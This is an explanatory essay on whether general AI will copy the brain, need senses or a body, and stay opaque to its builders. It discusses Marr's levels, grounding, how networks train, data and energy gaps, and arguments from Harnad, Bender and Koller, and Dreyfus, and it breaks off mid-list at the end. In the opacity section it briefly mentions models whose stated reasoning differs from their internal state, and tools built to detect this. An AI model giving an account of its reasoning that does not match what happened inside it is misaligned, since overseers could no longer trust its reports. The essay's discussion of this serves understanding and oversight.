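# Whether general AI will resemble the brain and remain opaque to its builders

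## The three claims and the terms they use

General AI, also called artificial general intelligence or AGI, is AI that can do the range of intellectual work a capable human can. People compared thinking machines to brains before such machines existed. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who were trying to describe how the human nervous system works, treated each nerve cell as a logic device that is either on or off. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025) traces artificial neural networks back to their work. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, and its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. The leading AI systems of 2026 are neural networks.

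Writers on general AI often make three claims together. The claim about architecture is that general AI will copy the brain. In its strongest form, it says that nothing can have general intelligence unless it works as a brain does. The claim about senses is that general AI will need human-like senses or a body, so a system that learns only from text could never have general intelligence, however much text it had. The claim about opacity is that neither the system nor its builders will be able to explain how it works, and that no amount of research will change this.

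In these strong forms, the claims are about what must be true, so one clear counterexample would refute any of them. People also hold weaker versions, which are forecasts about what engineers will happen to build and need different evidence. Some of that evidence may already exist. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could qualify as AGI. It also reported that AI's makers admit they do not fully understand their own systems.

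### Levels of resemblance to a brain

Calling an AI "brain-like" means little unless we specify how it resembles the brain. The usual way to specify this comes from the neuroscientist David Marr. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of his book *Vision*, Marr (1982) held that fully understanding any information-processing device requires three levels of description, which he illustrated with a supermarket cash register.

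The top level is what the device does and why. A cash register adds, and Marr showed why addition is the right operation. Buying nothing should cost nothing, the total should not change if the goods reach the cashier in a different order or are split into two piles and paid for separately, and returning an item should cancel its price. Together those conditions define addition. The middle level is the procedure, which covers how the device represents numbers and the steps it uses to combine them. It might use Arabic numerals, for example, and add from the right, carrying when a sum passes nine. The bottom level is the physical machinery. A child doing sums on paper may follow the same procedure as the cash register with none of the same parts. Marr also mentions a noughts-and-crosses machine that two of his contemporaries built out of Tinkertoys, a children's construction set.

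Marr thought the levels were only loosely coupled, with a wide choice open at each, so the claim about architecture is several claims. As a claim about parts, it is very demanding, and nobody has offered a simple reason to believe it. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, dismissed the use of electricity in both brains and computers as a superficial similarity, because Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine would have been entirely mechanical yet equivalent, apart from speed and storage, to a modern digital computer. He advised looking for "mathematical analogies of function" instead. The case of wiring is less clear. By Marr's figures, a brain has about 10,000 times as many connections as nerve cells, while a conventional computer has roughly as many connections as logic gates. But a neural network running as software can have dense wiring that the chip lacks.

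At the top level, the claim is close to true by definition, because a system that does a human's intellectual work solves more or less the same problems as a human brain. The real dispute is at the middle level, over whether general AI must learn by the brain's rules and encode what it learns as the brain does.

### Senses, bodies and grounding

Embodiment means having a body, real or simulated, through which a system acts on the world and senses the results. A security camera on a wall is not embodied, because it senses but does not act. Grounding is a connection between a system's symbols and the things they stand for. The symbol grounding problem is the worry that symbols might lead only to other symbols and never to the world. Embodiment is one proposed solution to this problem, so the two terms need separate definitions.

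Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, found five ideas in circulation under the one word. Take a system's representation of "dog":

- Referential grounding connects it to actual dogs.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects it to the system's own sensory representations, such as an image of a dog.
- Relational grounding connects it to other words, such as "pet" and "furry".
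- Communicative grounding is the work two speakers do to make sure they mean the same thing by it.
- Epistemic grounding connects it to a store of facts about dogs.

In their view, only referential grounding determines whether a system's words are about anything. Sensorimotor grounding ties one internal representation to another, but it does not explain how either one connects to the world. They conclude that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, for example, yet they can refer to it through what others have told them. One can accept the distinction between the two kinds of grounding without accepting this conclusion about bodies.

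The word "need" is also ambiguous. General AI might need senses only while it learns, much as a person who goes blind at forty keeps most of what they learned through sight. It might need them throughout, or it might need some channel to the world but no particular one. Turing leaned towards the last of these. He thought a machine without legs, and perhaps without eyes, could still be a good pupil. He cited Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, as proof that education is possible as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions. But Keller had a body and a sense of touch, so her case is evidence against the need for particular senses and doesn't show whether a mind could do without any.

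### How a network learns

The claim about opacity is hard to assess without some idea of how engineers make these systems. They train a network by adjusting its weights step by step to reduce its errors. An example with one weight is enough to show the method.

Suppose a network has to learn the price of an apple from past bills. Its output is its weight, *w*, times the number of apples. Apples cost 5 pence each, but the network is given only the bills. *w* starts at 3, and the first example is two apples for 10 pence.

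1. Compute the output: 3 × 2 = 6.
2. Measure the error: 6 − 10 = −4, which squares to 16.
3. Find the slope, meaning how fast the squared error changes as *w* changes: 2 × (−4) × 2 = −16. The minus sign means that a larger *w* would give a smaller error.
4. Move *w* a little way downhill by subtracting a small fraction of the slope, here 0.05: 3 − 0.05 × (−16) = 3.8.

The output for two apples is now 7.6, and the squared error has dropped from 16 to 5.76. Repeating the steps moves *w* to 4.28, then to about 4.57, and so on towards 5. These four steps are the learning algorithm, which was written by a person and never changes.

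In this case anyone can read the trained model, because its one weight is the price. If the model instead has two weights in a row, so that the output is *a* × *b* × apples, any pair whose product is 5 will work, such as 2 and 2.5 or 10 and 0.5. Which pair training arrives at depends on where the weights started, and only their product is the price. Larger networks have the same problem on a much larger scale, and they add non-linear steps between the layers. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, already had more than 100 billion weights. A method called backpropagation finds the slope for every weight at once.

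Turing asked how learning can change a machine's rules if those rules fully describe how it will behave. He answered that the rules which change are "of a rather less pretentious kind" and hold only for a time. In a neural network, learning changes the weights while the algorithm stays fixed.

### What a transformer does

Most language models are transformers, a type of network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Language models train mainly on predicting text. In outline, a transformer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The design's defining step is self-attention. For each token, the network scores how relevant the other tokens in view are, converts the scores into shares that add up to one, and mixes in information from those tokens in proportion. After "The keys to the cabinet", for example,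 a model needs to give "keys" a large share and "cabinet" a small one to continue with "are" rather than "is". A small further network then processes each vector separately. Large models repeat these two steps through many layers. The model then uses the last vector to compute a probability for every possible next token. Training compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next and slightly adjusts all the weights to make that token more probable. Developers often train the model further, for instance on people's rankings of its answers.

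The code that people write for a transformer can be short. In *microgpt* (2026), Karpathy fitted the complete procedure for training and running a small one into 200 lines of Python and remarked that "Everything else is just efficiency." His network trains on 32,000 names, one character at a time. According to The Daily Compress' *microgpt* (2026), a summary of his post, the network has 4,192 weights, and its error falls from about 3.3 to about 2.37 over 1,000 training steps. An error of 3.3 means the network gives the right symbol a probability of about 4 per cent, the same as guessing blindly among its 27 symbols, and an error of 2.37 corresponds to about 9 per cent. A programmer can read the 200 lines in an afternoon and can easily read the 4,192 weights too, but cannot learn what the weights do by reading them.

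Zednik (2019) points out in *Solving the Black Box Problem* that developers choose the architecture, the learning algorithm and the training data, but not the values of the weights, so they do not wholly determine how the machine solves its problem. Although they can look up those values, they are often the first to ask for an explanation.

### Kinds of opacity

*Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021), drawing on work by Cynthia Rudin, distinguishes two kinds of opaque system. Some are opaque only because a company keeps them secret, and their creators may understand them well. Others are too complex for any human to understand. The claim about opacity concerns only the second kind, and it covers three different failures.

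A model can be opaque to its builders in three ways. In a failure of foresight, builders cannot say before training what abilities and habits the model will develop. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a review with contributions from over 100 experts, states that how and why models acquire new capabilities is often hard to predict "even for developers", in a passage quoted by Computer Weekly. In a failure of explanation, builders cannot say what internal steps produce the finished model's behaviour. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that nobody can say with any precision why a model picks one word rather than another when, for example, it sums up a financial report. He compared the work to growing a plant, where the gardener sets the water, light and trellis but does not determine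 the exact shape. In a failure of self-explanation, the model's own account of its reasoning does not match what happened inside it. Axios reported that Google DeepMind builds tools to look for "discrepancies between a model's communicated reasoning and its internal state".

Each of these failures can occur without the others. Brewers could predict fermentation for centuries before anyone could explain it. A pocket calculator cannot explain how it works, though its makers can explain it completely.

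In a 1950 paper, Turing touched on two of the three claims. Early on, while deciding what should count as a machine, he wanted to allow for one "whose manner of operation cannot be satisfactorily described by its constructors" because they had built it by largely experimental methods. (He soon narrowed the field to digital computers for a separate reason, because a definition that let in every technique might also let in a human being reared from a single cell.) Near the end, he predicted that people who teach a machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", and so unable to explain it, but might still foresee some of what it does. He contrasted this with ordinary computing, in which the aim is a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment.

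In the same paper, Turing gives the reverse case. He had written a small program for the Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the next. He could have explained the program himself, so whether a system is opaque depends on who is trying to understand it. Zednik adopts a definition of this sort from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, in which a system is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all the elements relevant to explaining it. Humphreys used a stronger term, essential opacity, for cases where the person could not come to know them, given limits of time, money and computing power. Amodei describes ordinary opacity. The strong claim requires essential opacity, as did John von Neumann's suggestion in 1948 that the simplest description of some of the brain's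 abilities might be its own wiring diagram.

### Why none of the claims entails another

A system can be made of nerve cells and still be explicable. Marr described 14 years of work by Werner Reichardt's group in Tübingen on how houseflies steer by sight. The group found about five separate, rigid and very fast control systems, with a delay of only 21 milliseconds between a visual signal and a change in the fly's turning force. It also wrote equations for how a fly tracks a moving target. Marr estimated that this account covered perhaps 60 per cent of fly vision. The case shows that opacity has to come from something besides resemblance to a brain, and size is the obvious candidate. It does not show that anyone could understand a brain-like general AI, because a fly is very far from general intelligence.

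Conversely, a program can be opaque without resembling a brain. Turing imagined improving a learning machine by a kind of artificial evolution, in which an experimenter tries changes to its structure and judges the results. He expected this to be faster than natural selection because the experimenter could trace the causes of some weaknesses and choose changes to fix them. But the experimenter judges a change by whether the machine learns better, and a machine can learn better without resembling a brain or being easy to understand.

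An AI can have senses and a body whether or not it resembles the brain or is opaque to its builders. SHRDLU, a program that Terry Winograd developed at MIT in 1968, moved blocks around a simulated world in response to typed English. It followed explicit rules that any programmer could inspect, and it was nothing like a brain. Conversely, a network could copy the brain's learning rules but train only on text.

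The claims are, however, connected when it comes to evidence. Testing whether a trained network uses the brain's procedures requires knowing what procedures the network uses, which its builders have trouble saying. They know its hardware completely and its training objective exactly, but they lack knowledge of Marr's middle level, which the serious version of the claim about architecture also concerns. According to Zednik, one problem with opacity is that it makes any similarity between artificial networks and biological brains hard to judge.

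## Arguments from principle that general AI must resemble the brain

Some researchers use general facts, such as how rare minds are or what current AI lacks, to argue that general AI will resemble the brain, without comparing any particular network with one. Most of them go no further than advising engineers where to look for ideas. Each argument needs a further premise to support the stronger claim that nothing unlike a brain could have general intelligence, and that premise is usually the hardest to defend.

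### The brain as the only known example

Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2017), in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, argued from the fact that the brain exists. All four authors worked at DeepMind, the AI company that Demis Hassabis co-founded. Their reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. The space of possible designs for an intelligent machine is vast, and probably very few of those designs would work.
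2. The human brain is the only existing proof that a working design is possible.
3. When working designs are rare, it makes sense to search near one that works.
4. So people who want to build general AI should study the brain.

The paper reaches a modest conclusion. It favors borrowing the brain's algorithms and representations, which it places at the top two of Marr's three levels, and treats the biological machinery as less important. It calls biological plausibility "a guide, not a strict requirement". The stronger claim that general AI must resemble the brain would need the further premise that only the brain's design works.

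A single example, the brain, can't show that general intelligence requires a brain-like design. Evolution could only modify the nerve cells that animals already had, so it never tried most designs, and its success with brains is little evidence about whether the others would work. The example is also subject to a selection effect, because anyone who asks how common minds are must have one. They will find at least one example whether working designs are common or extremely rare.

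The brain may no longer be the only example of general intelligence. In Poggio Lab's *Interview Blaise Aguera y Arcas*, the AI researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas says he finds it "extremely confusing" that many of his peers deny that current models have general intelligence. He concedes that the models are "jagged" but says they are better than he is at many things. If he is right, the second known example came from training models to predict the next token of text, which he had not expected to achieve this.

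The neuroscientist Samuel Gershman has a different objection. In *Just looking* (Gershman, 2021), he argues that nobody can work out how a brain works just by looking at it, because scientists have no "innocent eye". He took the phrase from John Ruskin, who wanted painters to see patches of colour without thinking about what they signified. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found by accident that some cells in a cat's visual cortex respond to edges, when the edge of a glass slide cast a faint line on the cat's retina. But they could recognise what they had found only because they already had the concept of an edge.

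The description of these visual cortex cells as edge detectors may also be wrong. Many of them fire less when an edge grows longer, which is odd for an edge detector. In 1999 Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard trained a small network to predict its visual input, and its units also responded to edges but fired less for long ones. They proposed that the cells signal prediction errors, which are smaller for long edges because those are easy to predict. Rao and Ballard reached this explanation by considering the problem the brain has to solve. Gershman also cites a test in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied neuroscientists' data analysis methods to a microprocessor. The methods identified some patterns but not the principles on which the chip works.

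Gershman (2024), in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, describes a dilemma for brain-inspired AI. Loose inspiration hardly constrains the design, while specific inspiration requires a computational theory to decide which of the brain's countless details to copy. But if engineers need that theory before they look at the brain, they could also build from it directly. Gershman does accept another use of neuroscience, proposed by Hassabis and colleagues, in which finding a known algorithm in the brain is a reason to keep working on that algorithm.

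### Same problem, same solution

Some problems have so few workable solutions that everyone who solves them ends up with much the same design. If general intelligence is such a problem, general AI will resemble the brain even if its builders never study one. This argument from convergence doesn't require anyone to extract principles from brain data, so Gershman's objection doesn't apply to it.

The usual counterexample is that aeroplanes fly "despite bearing little resemblance to birds" (Genetic Literacy Project, *The human brain may not be such a great model for designing*, 2020). Both stay up by pushing air downwards with wings, but a bird's wings also drive it forward, while an aeroplane has separate engines for that and no feathers or muscles.

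Eyes look like a better case for convergence. Octopuses and vertebrates separately evolved camera-like eyes, in which a lens focuses an image on a sheet of light-sensitive cells. But in a human eye, the nerve fibres run in front of those cells and leave through a gap in the sheet, which causes a blind spot. An octopus's fibres run behind the cells, so it has no blind spot. Insects mostly see through compound eyes, which have many small lenses and form an image differently.

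In both cases convergence is strong at Marr's top level, since a wing has to produce lift and an eye has to sort light by direction. At the middle level there seem to be a few workable procedures, and at the level of parts the resemblance mostly disappears. Artificial networks fit this pattern at the level of parts. They work even though they descend from McCulloch and Pitts's original account of the nerve cell, which the science historian Matthew Cobb, quoted in Quanta Magazine, calls "complete rubbish".

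The argument has a further difficulty at the middle level, because designers who face the same problem under different constraints may solve it differently. A brain has to learn with slow, noisy cells that mostly respond to their neighbours. Backpropagation needs precise, synchronized error signals to travel back through the whole network. Graphics chips do this easily, but most neuroscientists doubt that a brain could.

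Transformers also appear to work differently from the brain. According to The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*, a brain tracks time through its own continuously changing activity, while a transformer has access to all the words at once and tags each with its position. Self-attention also multiplies one set of activities by another, which would be awkward for nerve cells. Shankar, Pan and colleagues (2025), however, hold that transformer attention mirrors mechanisms in the cortex. Both descriptions can be fair, because brains and transformers both pick out what is relevant but appear to do it by different steps.

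The idea of convergence still has some support. Gershman observes that algorithms designed to solve engineering problems are often good models of brain function. In *Direct-fit to nature*, Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020) ask whether brains learn much as artificial networks do, by brute-force fitting to enormous numbers of observations. If so, the two share a broad learning principle even though their learning rules differ. Gershman treats convergence as a useful clue, but "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a good algorithm. How far it extends to internal representations has to be measured.

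### What brains do that current AI does not

A more practical argument starts from AI's weaknesses:

1. Brains keep learning throughout life, store lasting memories, learn from little data and use little energy.
2. Current AI does these things badly or not at all.
3. General AI must do them about as well as a brain.
4. Only the brain's designs can achieve that.
5. So general AI must adopt the brain's designs.

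AI models and brains differ enormously in how much data and energy they use. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that a 12-year-old has encountered about 100 million words. It also lists the amount of training data for several open models, including about 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3.1, 36 trillion for Qwen 3 and 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout. At roughly three-quarters of a word per token, Qwen 3 trained on 27 trillion words, or 270,000 times as many as the child encountered. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel puts the range for frontier models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, compared with about 200 million for a person reaching adulthood.

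A brain runs on roughly 20 watts. According to the LessWrong post, companies typically run a frontier language model on about eight H200 chips, each of which can draw 700 watts. Together the chips can draw 5,600 watts, as much as 280 brains, although one such machine serves many users at once. Training takes far more power. Patel writes of "gigawatts", and one gigawatt would power 50 million brains. A brain uses about 3.2 megawatt-hours between birth and the age of 18, which a one-gigawatt data centre uses in about 11 seconds. Gershman once suggested to the directors of a new Harvard institute that, if they really wanted biologically inspired AI, they should limit its computing to the wattage of a light bulb, but they did not adopt his suggestion.

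#### Memory and continual learning

The most specific argument for a brain-like design concerns memory. Park (2026), in *Position*, a paper presented at a leading machine-learning conference, argues that general AI needs a counterpart to the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain that is central to explicit memory. Explicit memory holds facts and events and can store one after a single exposure, while implicit memory builds up skills and habits by repetition. Park argues that language models have only implicit memory, because they learn gradually from errors and respond automatically. In Park's view, planning, logical reasoning and knowing what one does not know all depend on explicit memory, so implicit learning alone cannot produce general AI.

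Park sets out eight requirements for an artificial version, and a simple example shows how several of them work together. Suppose an afternoon at the beach activates three units out of thousands, standing for "summer", "sand" and "waves". The memory immediately strengthens the links between those three, whether or not the system had predicted them. Later, the word "summer" activates one unit, and the links activate the other two. Training by error, by contrast, changes the weights only a little each time, and only to the extent that the output was wrong.

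An engineer could accept all of these requirements without copying the hippocampus. They specify what the memory must do and, in part, how, but Park says they do not amount to a complete biological replica. Park also discusses a proposal by Shang and colleagues (2024) that pairs a language model with a long-term memory, which starts out as ordinary written language.

The premise that implicit learning cannot be enough is also doubtful. Park wrote that solving high-level logical problems by statistical habit alone would be "nearly impossible". Yet Tao and colleagues (2026), in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, accept that AI can now solve major mathematical problems. Park argues that language models do so well because they see more text than any person could and can compute a separate correction for every weight, which would be too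 demanding for any organism. But this explanation weakens the premise, because if implicit learning on an inhuman scale can do what explicit memory does, general AI may not need explicit memory.

Park proposes testing whether a model has explicit memory by keeping every multiplication problem out of its training, teaching it only addition and the definition of multiplication, and seeing whether it can multiply. The test would help to show how a model reasons, but it would not show that a model has to reason that way to be generally intelligent.

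*NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), a report based on an August 2025 workshop, describes language models as learning only during one long, expensive training run, after which their weights don't change with use. Attempts to add continual learning tend to damage what the model has already learned. People, by contrast, consolidate new memories during sleep with little harm to old ones. The report also recommends neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate nerve cells, to save energy. It mostly presents brain designs as a promising source of improvements rather than as the only approach that could work.

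#### Is the data gap real?

The LessWrong post argues that most of the data gap comes from unfair comparisons. People bring years of experience to any new task, while a network often starts from nothing. The post cites an experiment in which Dubey and colleagues (2018) disguised the familiar objects in a simple video game. Players took more than twenty minutes to finish the disguised version, compared with under two for the original. Children also learn from much more than words. By the post's estimate, a 12-year-old's eyes have sent the brain about 15 times as much information as there is in the largest of those text collections.

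Patel thinks the gap is real. People who are blind or deaf miss much of that sensory information and are no less intelligent. Evolution can't have supplied the missing training either, because the human genome holds only about three billion letters, far too few to store the terabytes of weights in a frontier model. He suggests that evolution supplied, at most, good settings and goals for learning.

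His argument about size is the most exact. The brain has something like 100 trillion connections, many more than the largest models have weights, and larger networks need less data. In 2022 DeepMind researchers fitted a formula to this trade-off:

loss = *E* + *A*/*N*^0.34 + *B*/*D*^0.28

Loss is the model's prediction error, *N* is the number of weights, *D* is the number of training tokens, and *E*, *A* and *B* are constants. When developers split their computing power optimally between size and data, the size term is about 0.82 times the data term. An infinitely large model would have no size term, so its data term could be 1.82 times as large at the same loss. Because the data term shrinks slowly as data grows, the model could reach that loss with about 8.5 times less data (1.82^(1/0.28)). Patel rounds this to ten. That would account for little of a gap of 100,000 times or more, so he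 concludes that people are "on a different scaling curve altogether".

If he is right, today's networks do not learn as brains do, but that does not settle whether better ones must. EfficientZero V2, a program that learns a model of a game and uses it to plan, beat the human baseline on average across 26 Atari games after about two hours of play, though it did so on only 15 of them individually. The LessWrong post suggests that the brain plans in a similar way, so closing the gap might make AI more like the brain. Other remedies have no obvious biological counterpart. After Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on patterns from cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change by simple rules, it learned from ordinary text about 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast.

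The weakest premise is that general AI must match the brain's efficiency. Patel himself notes that a company trains a model once and can spread the cost over billions of uses. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* predicts that AI will match human researchers while learning less efficiently than they do.

The brain's energy efficiency doesn't make other methods impossible either. A commenter on Steven Byrnes's *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* (2020) estimates that a computer could be 10,000 times less energy-efficient than a brain before its electricity cost as much as a minimum-wage worker. Such a computer would use 200 kilowatts, which costs 14 dollars an hour at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour. That expense may well push engineers towards the brain's methods.

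### Copying the brain without understanding it

Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks brain-like AI is likely, and his argument that it is feasible also bears on whether its builders would understand it. He first points out that evolved systems can be convoluted. In 1996 Adrian Thompson used artificial evolution to design a circuit on a reprogrammable chip. The circuit worked with 37 logic gates, which seemed too few, and behaved differently on supposedly identical chips. It appears to have exploited stray electrical effects that no engineer would have used. Byrnes expects brains to be full of such tricks. Researchers have spent decades studying a cluster of about thirty nerve cells in crustaceans and still cannot fully explain how it works.

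What that cluster does, however, is simple. It produces a rhythm, and Byrnes says he could do the same in one line of Python. He generalises from the case:

1. The brain may carry out a useful operation in a hopelessly complicated way.
2. If the operation is useful, people can work out what it achieves and why that helps.
3. People can then write ordinary code that achieves the same thing.
4. So people can build brain-like general AI long before they understand the brain.

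He is most confident about the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which he thinks is a fairly uniform system that learns to make predictions and choose actions. He is much less confident about the brainstem and hypothalamus, where he thinks instincts originate. An instinct might help in 500 situations and do harm in 499 others, with no simple reason behind it.

If this is right, the learning algorithm could be short and intelligible even though the trained model was as hard to understand as any other large network. The system would be brain-like, but its opacity would come from what it had learned rather than from the brain's biological complexity, which the engineers would have left out.

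Gershman's objection applies here too. Recognising the useful part of a rhythm generator is easy because everyone knows what a rhythm is. Nobody has a comparably complete account of what the neocortex computes, and even its uniformity is contested. Byrnes partly agrees. He thinks progress comes from researchers who already know what useful algorithms look like, and he calls his optimism a "not-terribly-justified gut feeling". He also acknowledges that many neuroscientists expect the work to take centuries. Even if he is right about the neocortex, it follows only that copying its algorithm is feasible, and engineers might still succeed with a different one.

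### The argument that general AI is impossible

Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, also start from the brain's complexity, and they reach the opposite conclusion. Their book sets the argument out in numbered steps, which come to this:

1. General AI needs technology at least about as intelligent as a human being.
2. The only way to engineer such technology is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
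3. Emulating a system requires a mathematical model that can predict its behaviour.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system, and the brain and nervous system are one.
5. So general AI is impossible.

They mean permanently impossible, like a perpetual motion machine, and they make the same claim about machines with the general intelligence of a crow.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but it depends on the premise that emulation is the only route to general AI. Without that premise, if nobody will ever model a brain mathematically, it follows only that nobody will emulate one. This would not rule out general AI built in some other way.

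Engineers already build networks without first modelling the system that produced the training data. The procedure that learned the price of an apple needed bills and a measure of error, but no model of the shopkeeper. A language model trains on text that human brains produced, without a model of those brains. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that predicting such text amounts to modelling the system that wrote it. But a language model only has to produce sensible continuations, which it can do without forecasting what any particular person will write next. Similarly, a weather simulation can produce realistic storms long after it has stopped matching the real weather, which casts doubt on the premise that emulation requires prediction.

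Conversation is a good test because Landgrebe and Smith's book treats command of language as a necessary condition for general AI and has a section titled "Why conversation machines are doomed to fail". Quanta Magazine reports that ChatGPT's text is now so conversational that some people are falling in love with it. Nobody had to model a brain to achieve this. Landgrebe and Smith do argue separately that approaches other than emulating the brain fail, and their case against general AI depends far more on those arguments than on the mathematics of complex systems.

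Their view of that mathematics is also a problem for anyone who expects general AI to copy the brain. If they are right that nobody can model a brain in software, any general AI that gets built will have to work in some other way.

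## Philosophical arguments that thought needs senses or a body

The idea that thought depends on the senses is much older than computers. Thomas Aquinas held that whatever is in the intellect was first in the senses, while Plato and Descartes believed the mind could think without them. Modern arguments concern whether a program that handles only text means anything by its words, and whether it will fail at tasks that people can do. A program might do those tasks without meaning anything by its words, so an argument that it lacks meaning doesn't necessarily show that it lacks ability.

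### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who named the symbol grounding problem, imagined in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990) someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more characters, so the learner never discovers what any of them stands for. Harnad thought learning Chinese this way would be difficult for someone who already speaks another language, though codebreakers have managed something similar with ancient scripts by drawing on their first language and their knowledge of the world. He thought it would be impossible for someone with no first language. He added in a footnote that the whole of Chinese literature would be no more help than the dictionary, and a language model's training data is much more like a literature than a dictionary.

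Harnad criticized the view that a mind is a symbol system, a program that manipulates tokens by explicit rules that depend only on the tokens' shapes. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle had argued that a person who knows no Chinese could follow such rules by hand and give sensible replies in Chinese without understanding them. The replies would have meaning only for the people who read them. Harnad asked how a system's symbols could mean something even if nobody interpreted them.

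Harnad's proposed answer is to ground words in the senses. To learn "horse", a system first forms copies of the shapes that horses cast on its sensory surfaces, which let it judge how alike two animals look. It then learns which features distinguish horses from anything it might confuse with them, and attaches the name to those features. If it has also learned "stripes" this way, it can learn "zebra" from words alone, as a horse with stripes, and could recognise the first zebra it sees. Harnad suggested that a neural network could learn the features. On this view, a language model's problem is that it trains only on words, not that it is a neural network.

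Only a small part of a vocabulary might need a direct connection to the senses. In *Language writ large* (2025), written as a dialogue with GPT-4, Harnad describes how he and his co-workers treated a dictionary as a network, with an arrow from each defining word to the word it defines. About 1,000 words were enough to define all the rest, and many different sets of that size would do. He doesn't think children learn a language from such a list, but he insists that every learner must connect some words directly to things, because a definition helps only a learner who already knows the words in it.

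Harnad concludes that a language model's words have no grounding, because its definitions have nothing to build on. A person can learn what a zebra is from GPT-4 because they already know about horses and stripes. The model's words are "parasitic" on the experience of the people who wrote its training text, as a dictionary's words are on the experience of its lexicographers. Yet Harnad admits that the models' abilities surprised him and that nobody understands how the models do so well. He guesses that language itself has regularities, apparent only in enormous amounts of text, that make up for some of what the models lack.

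### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, made a similar argument about language models. They define form as anything observable about language, such as sounds or marks on a page, and meaning as a relation between form and something outside language. Formally, meaning is a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is what a speaker intends to communicate with it. Understanding is the process of getting from *e* to *i*. A model trained only on text is given many expressions but none of the intentions, so in their view it cannot learn the pairs.

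Bender and Koller illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and exchange telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering A itself. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, the octopus can only repeat one of B's stock replies, "Cool idea, great job!" Later, a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus would fail here. When they put the bear question to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, it replied "You're not going to get away with this!", which doesn't answer the question.

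The prediction that the octopus would fail has held up poorly. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that later models often give plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult, and they retell the story with an octopus that A may never detect. Bender and Koller can reply that their argument covers only models trained on pure form. They allow that a model could learn some meaning from text paired with photographs, from comprehension exercises with marked answers, or even from computer code with tests that pair inputs with expected outputs, if developers equip the model to interpret those tests. Chat models also train on people's rankings of their answers, which plausibly goes beyond form too. But ordinary web text contains many quizzes with answers and worked examples. The more of this material the exemption covers, the fewer real language models the argument applies to.

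Machine translation is a further difficulty. Bender and Koller considered models that learn to translate from separate texts in two languages, without any translated sentences to compare. They conceded that if these models became as accurate as ones that learn from translated sentences, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, unless accurate translation does not require understanding. In *Can Large Language Models Think?*, a set of lecture slides, Chalmers (2023) reports that language models can already translate well after training on unpaired text. Bender and Koller could protect their claim about meaning by saying that translation does not require understanding, but then translation could not be used to test that claim.

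David Chalmers also suggests how a model could learn so much from text. Text does not logically determine what its words mean, but it can be evidence of their meaning. He imagines a model that trains on a huge number of questions and answers about the New York subway, such as how to get from 8th Street to City Hall (three stops downtown on the N, R or W line). A map would explain all these answers at once, so a sophisticated model would tend to work out which stations are on which lines and in what order. It still might not recognise City Hall station on arriving there, just as the octopus could not pick out a coconut from a row of objects.

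### Skill before abstract thought

Some philosophers and roboticists go further and hold that abstract thought grows out of skilled action, so a machine that begins with language begins in the wrong place. In his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus drew on Martin Heidegger to argue that knowing facts depends on knowing how to cope with the world. Someone can ride a bicycle without being able to say how, and Dreyfus thought that ordinary understanding rests on a great deal of such know-how.

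In "Intelligence without representation" (1991), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that moving and perceiving are the hard part of intelligence, because evolution took billions of years to produce animals that did both well and comparatively little time to add language and reasoning. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (Ma and Narayanan, 2026) says that Brooks considered perception and action the only necessary components of intelligence and treated internal models of the world as optimisations.

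AI has developed in the opposite order. Computers mastered chess long before robots could reliably pick up a chess piece, a pattern that researchers call Moravec's paradox. This supports Brooks's view that action is the harder problem. But this pattern and AI's success with major mathematical problems are both evidence against the view that machines must master action before abstract thought. A defender of Dreyfus could answer that skill did come first in the people whose writing the models learned from. That may be true, but if a machine can benefit from people's skills by learning from their writing, it may not need a body of its own.

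Chalmers partly agrees with Dreyfus. He accepts that text-only models lack bodily know-how, but observes that engineers can adapt them to control a body with surprisingly little extra training. He suggests that text may already supply much of the background that Dreyfus thought was missing.

### A thinker with no senses

Chalmers (2023), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, the published version of his lecture, states the argument against language models as follows:

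1. Language models lack sensory capacities.
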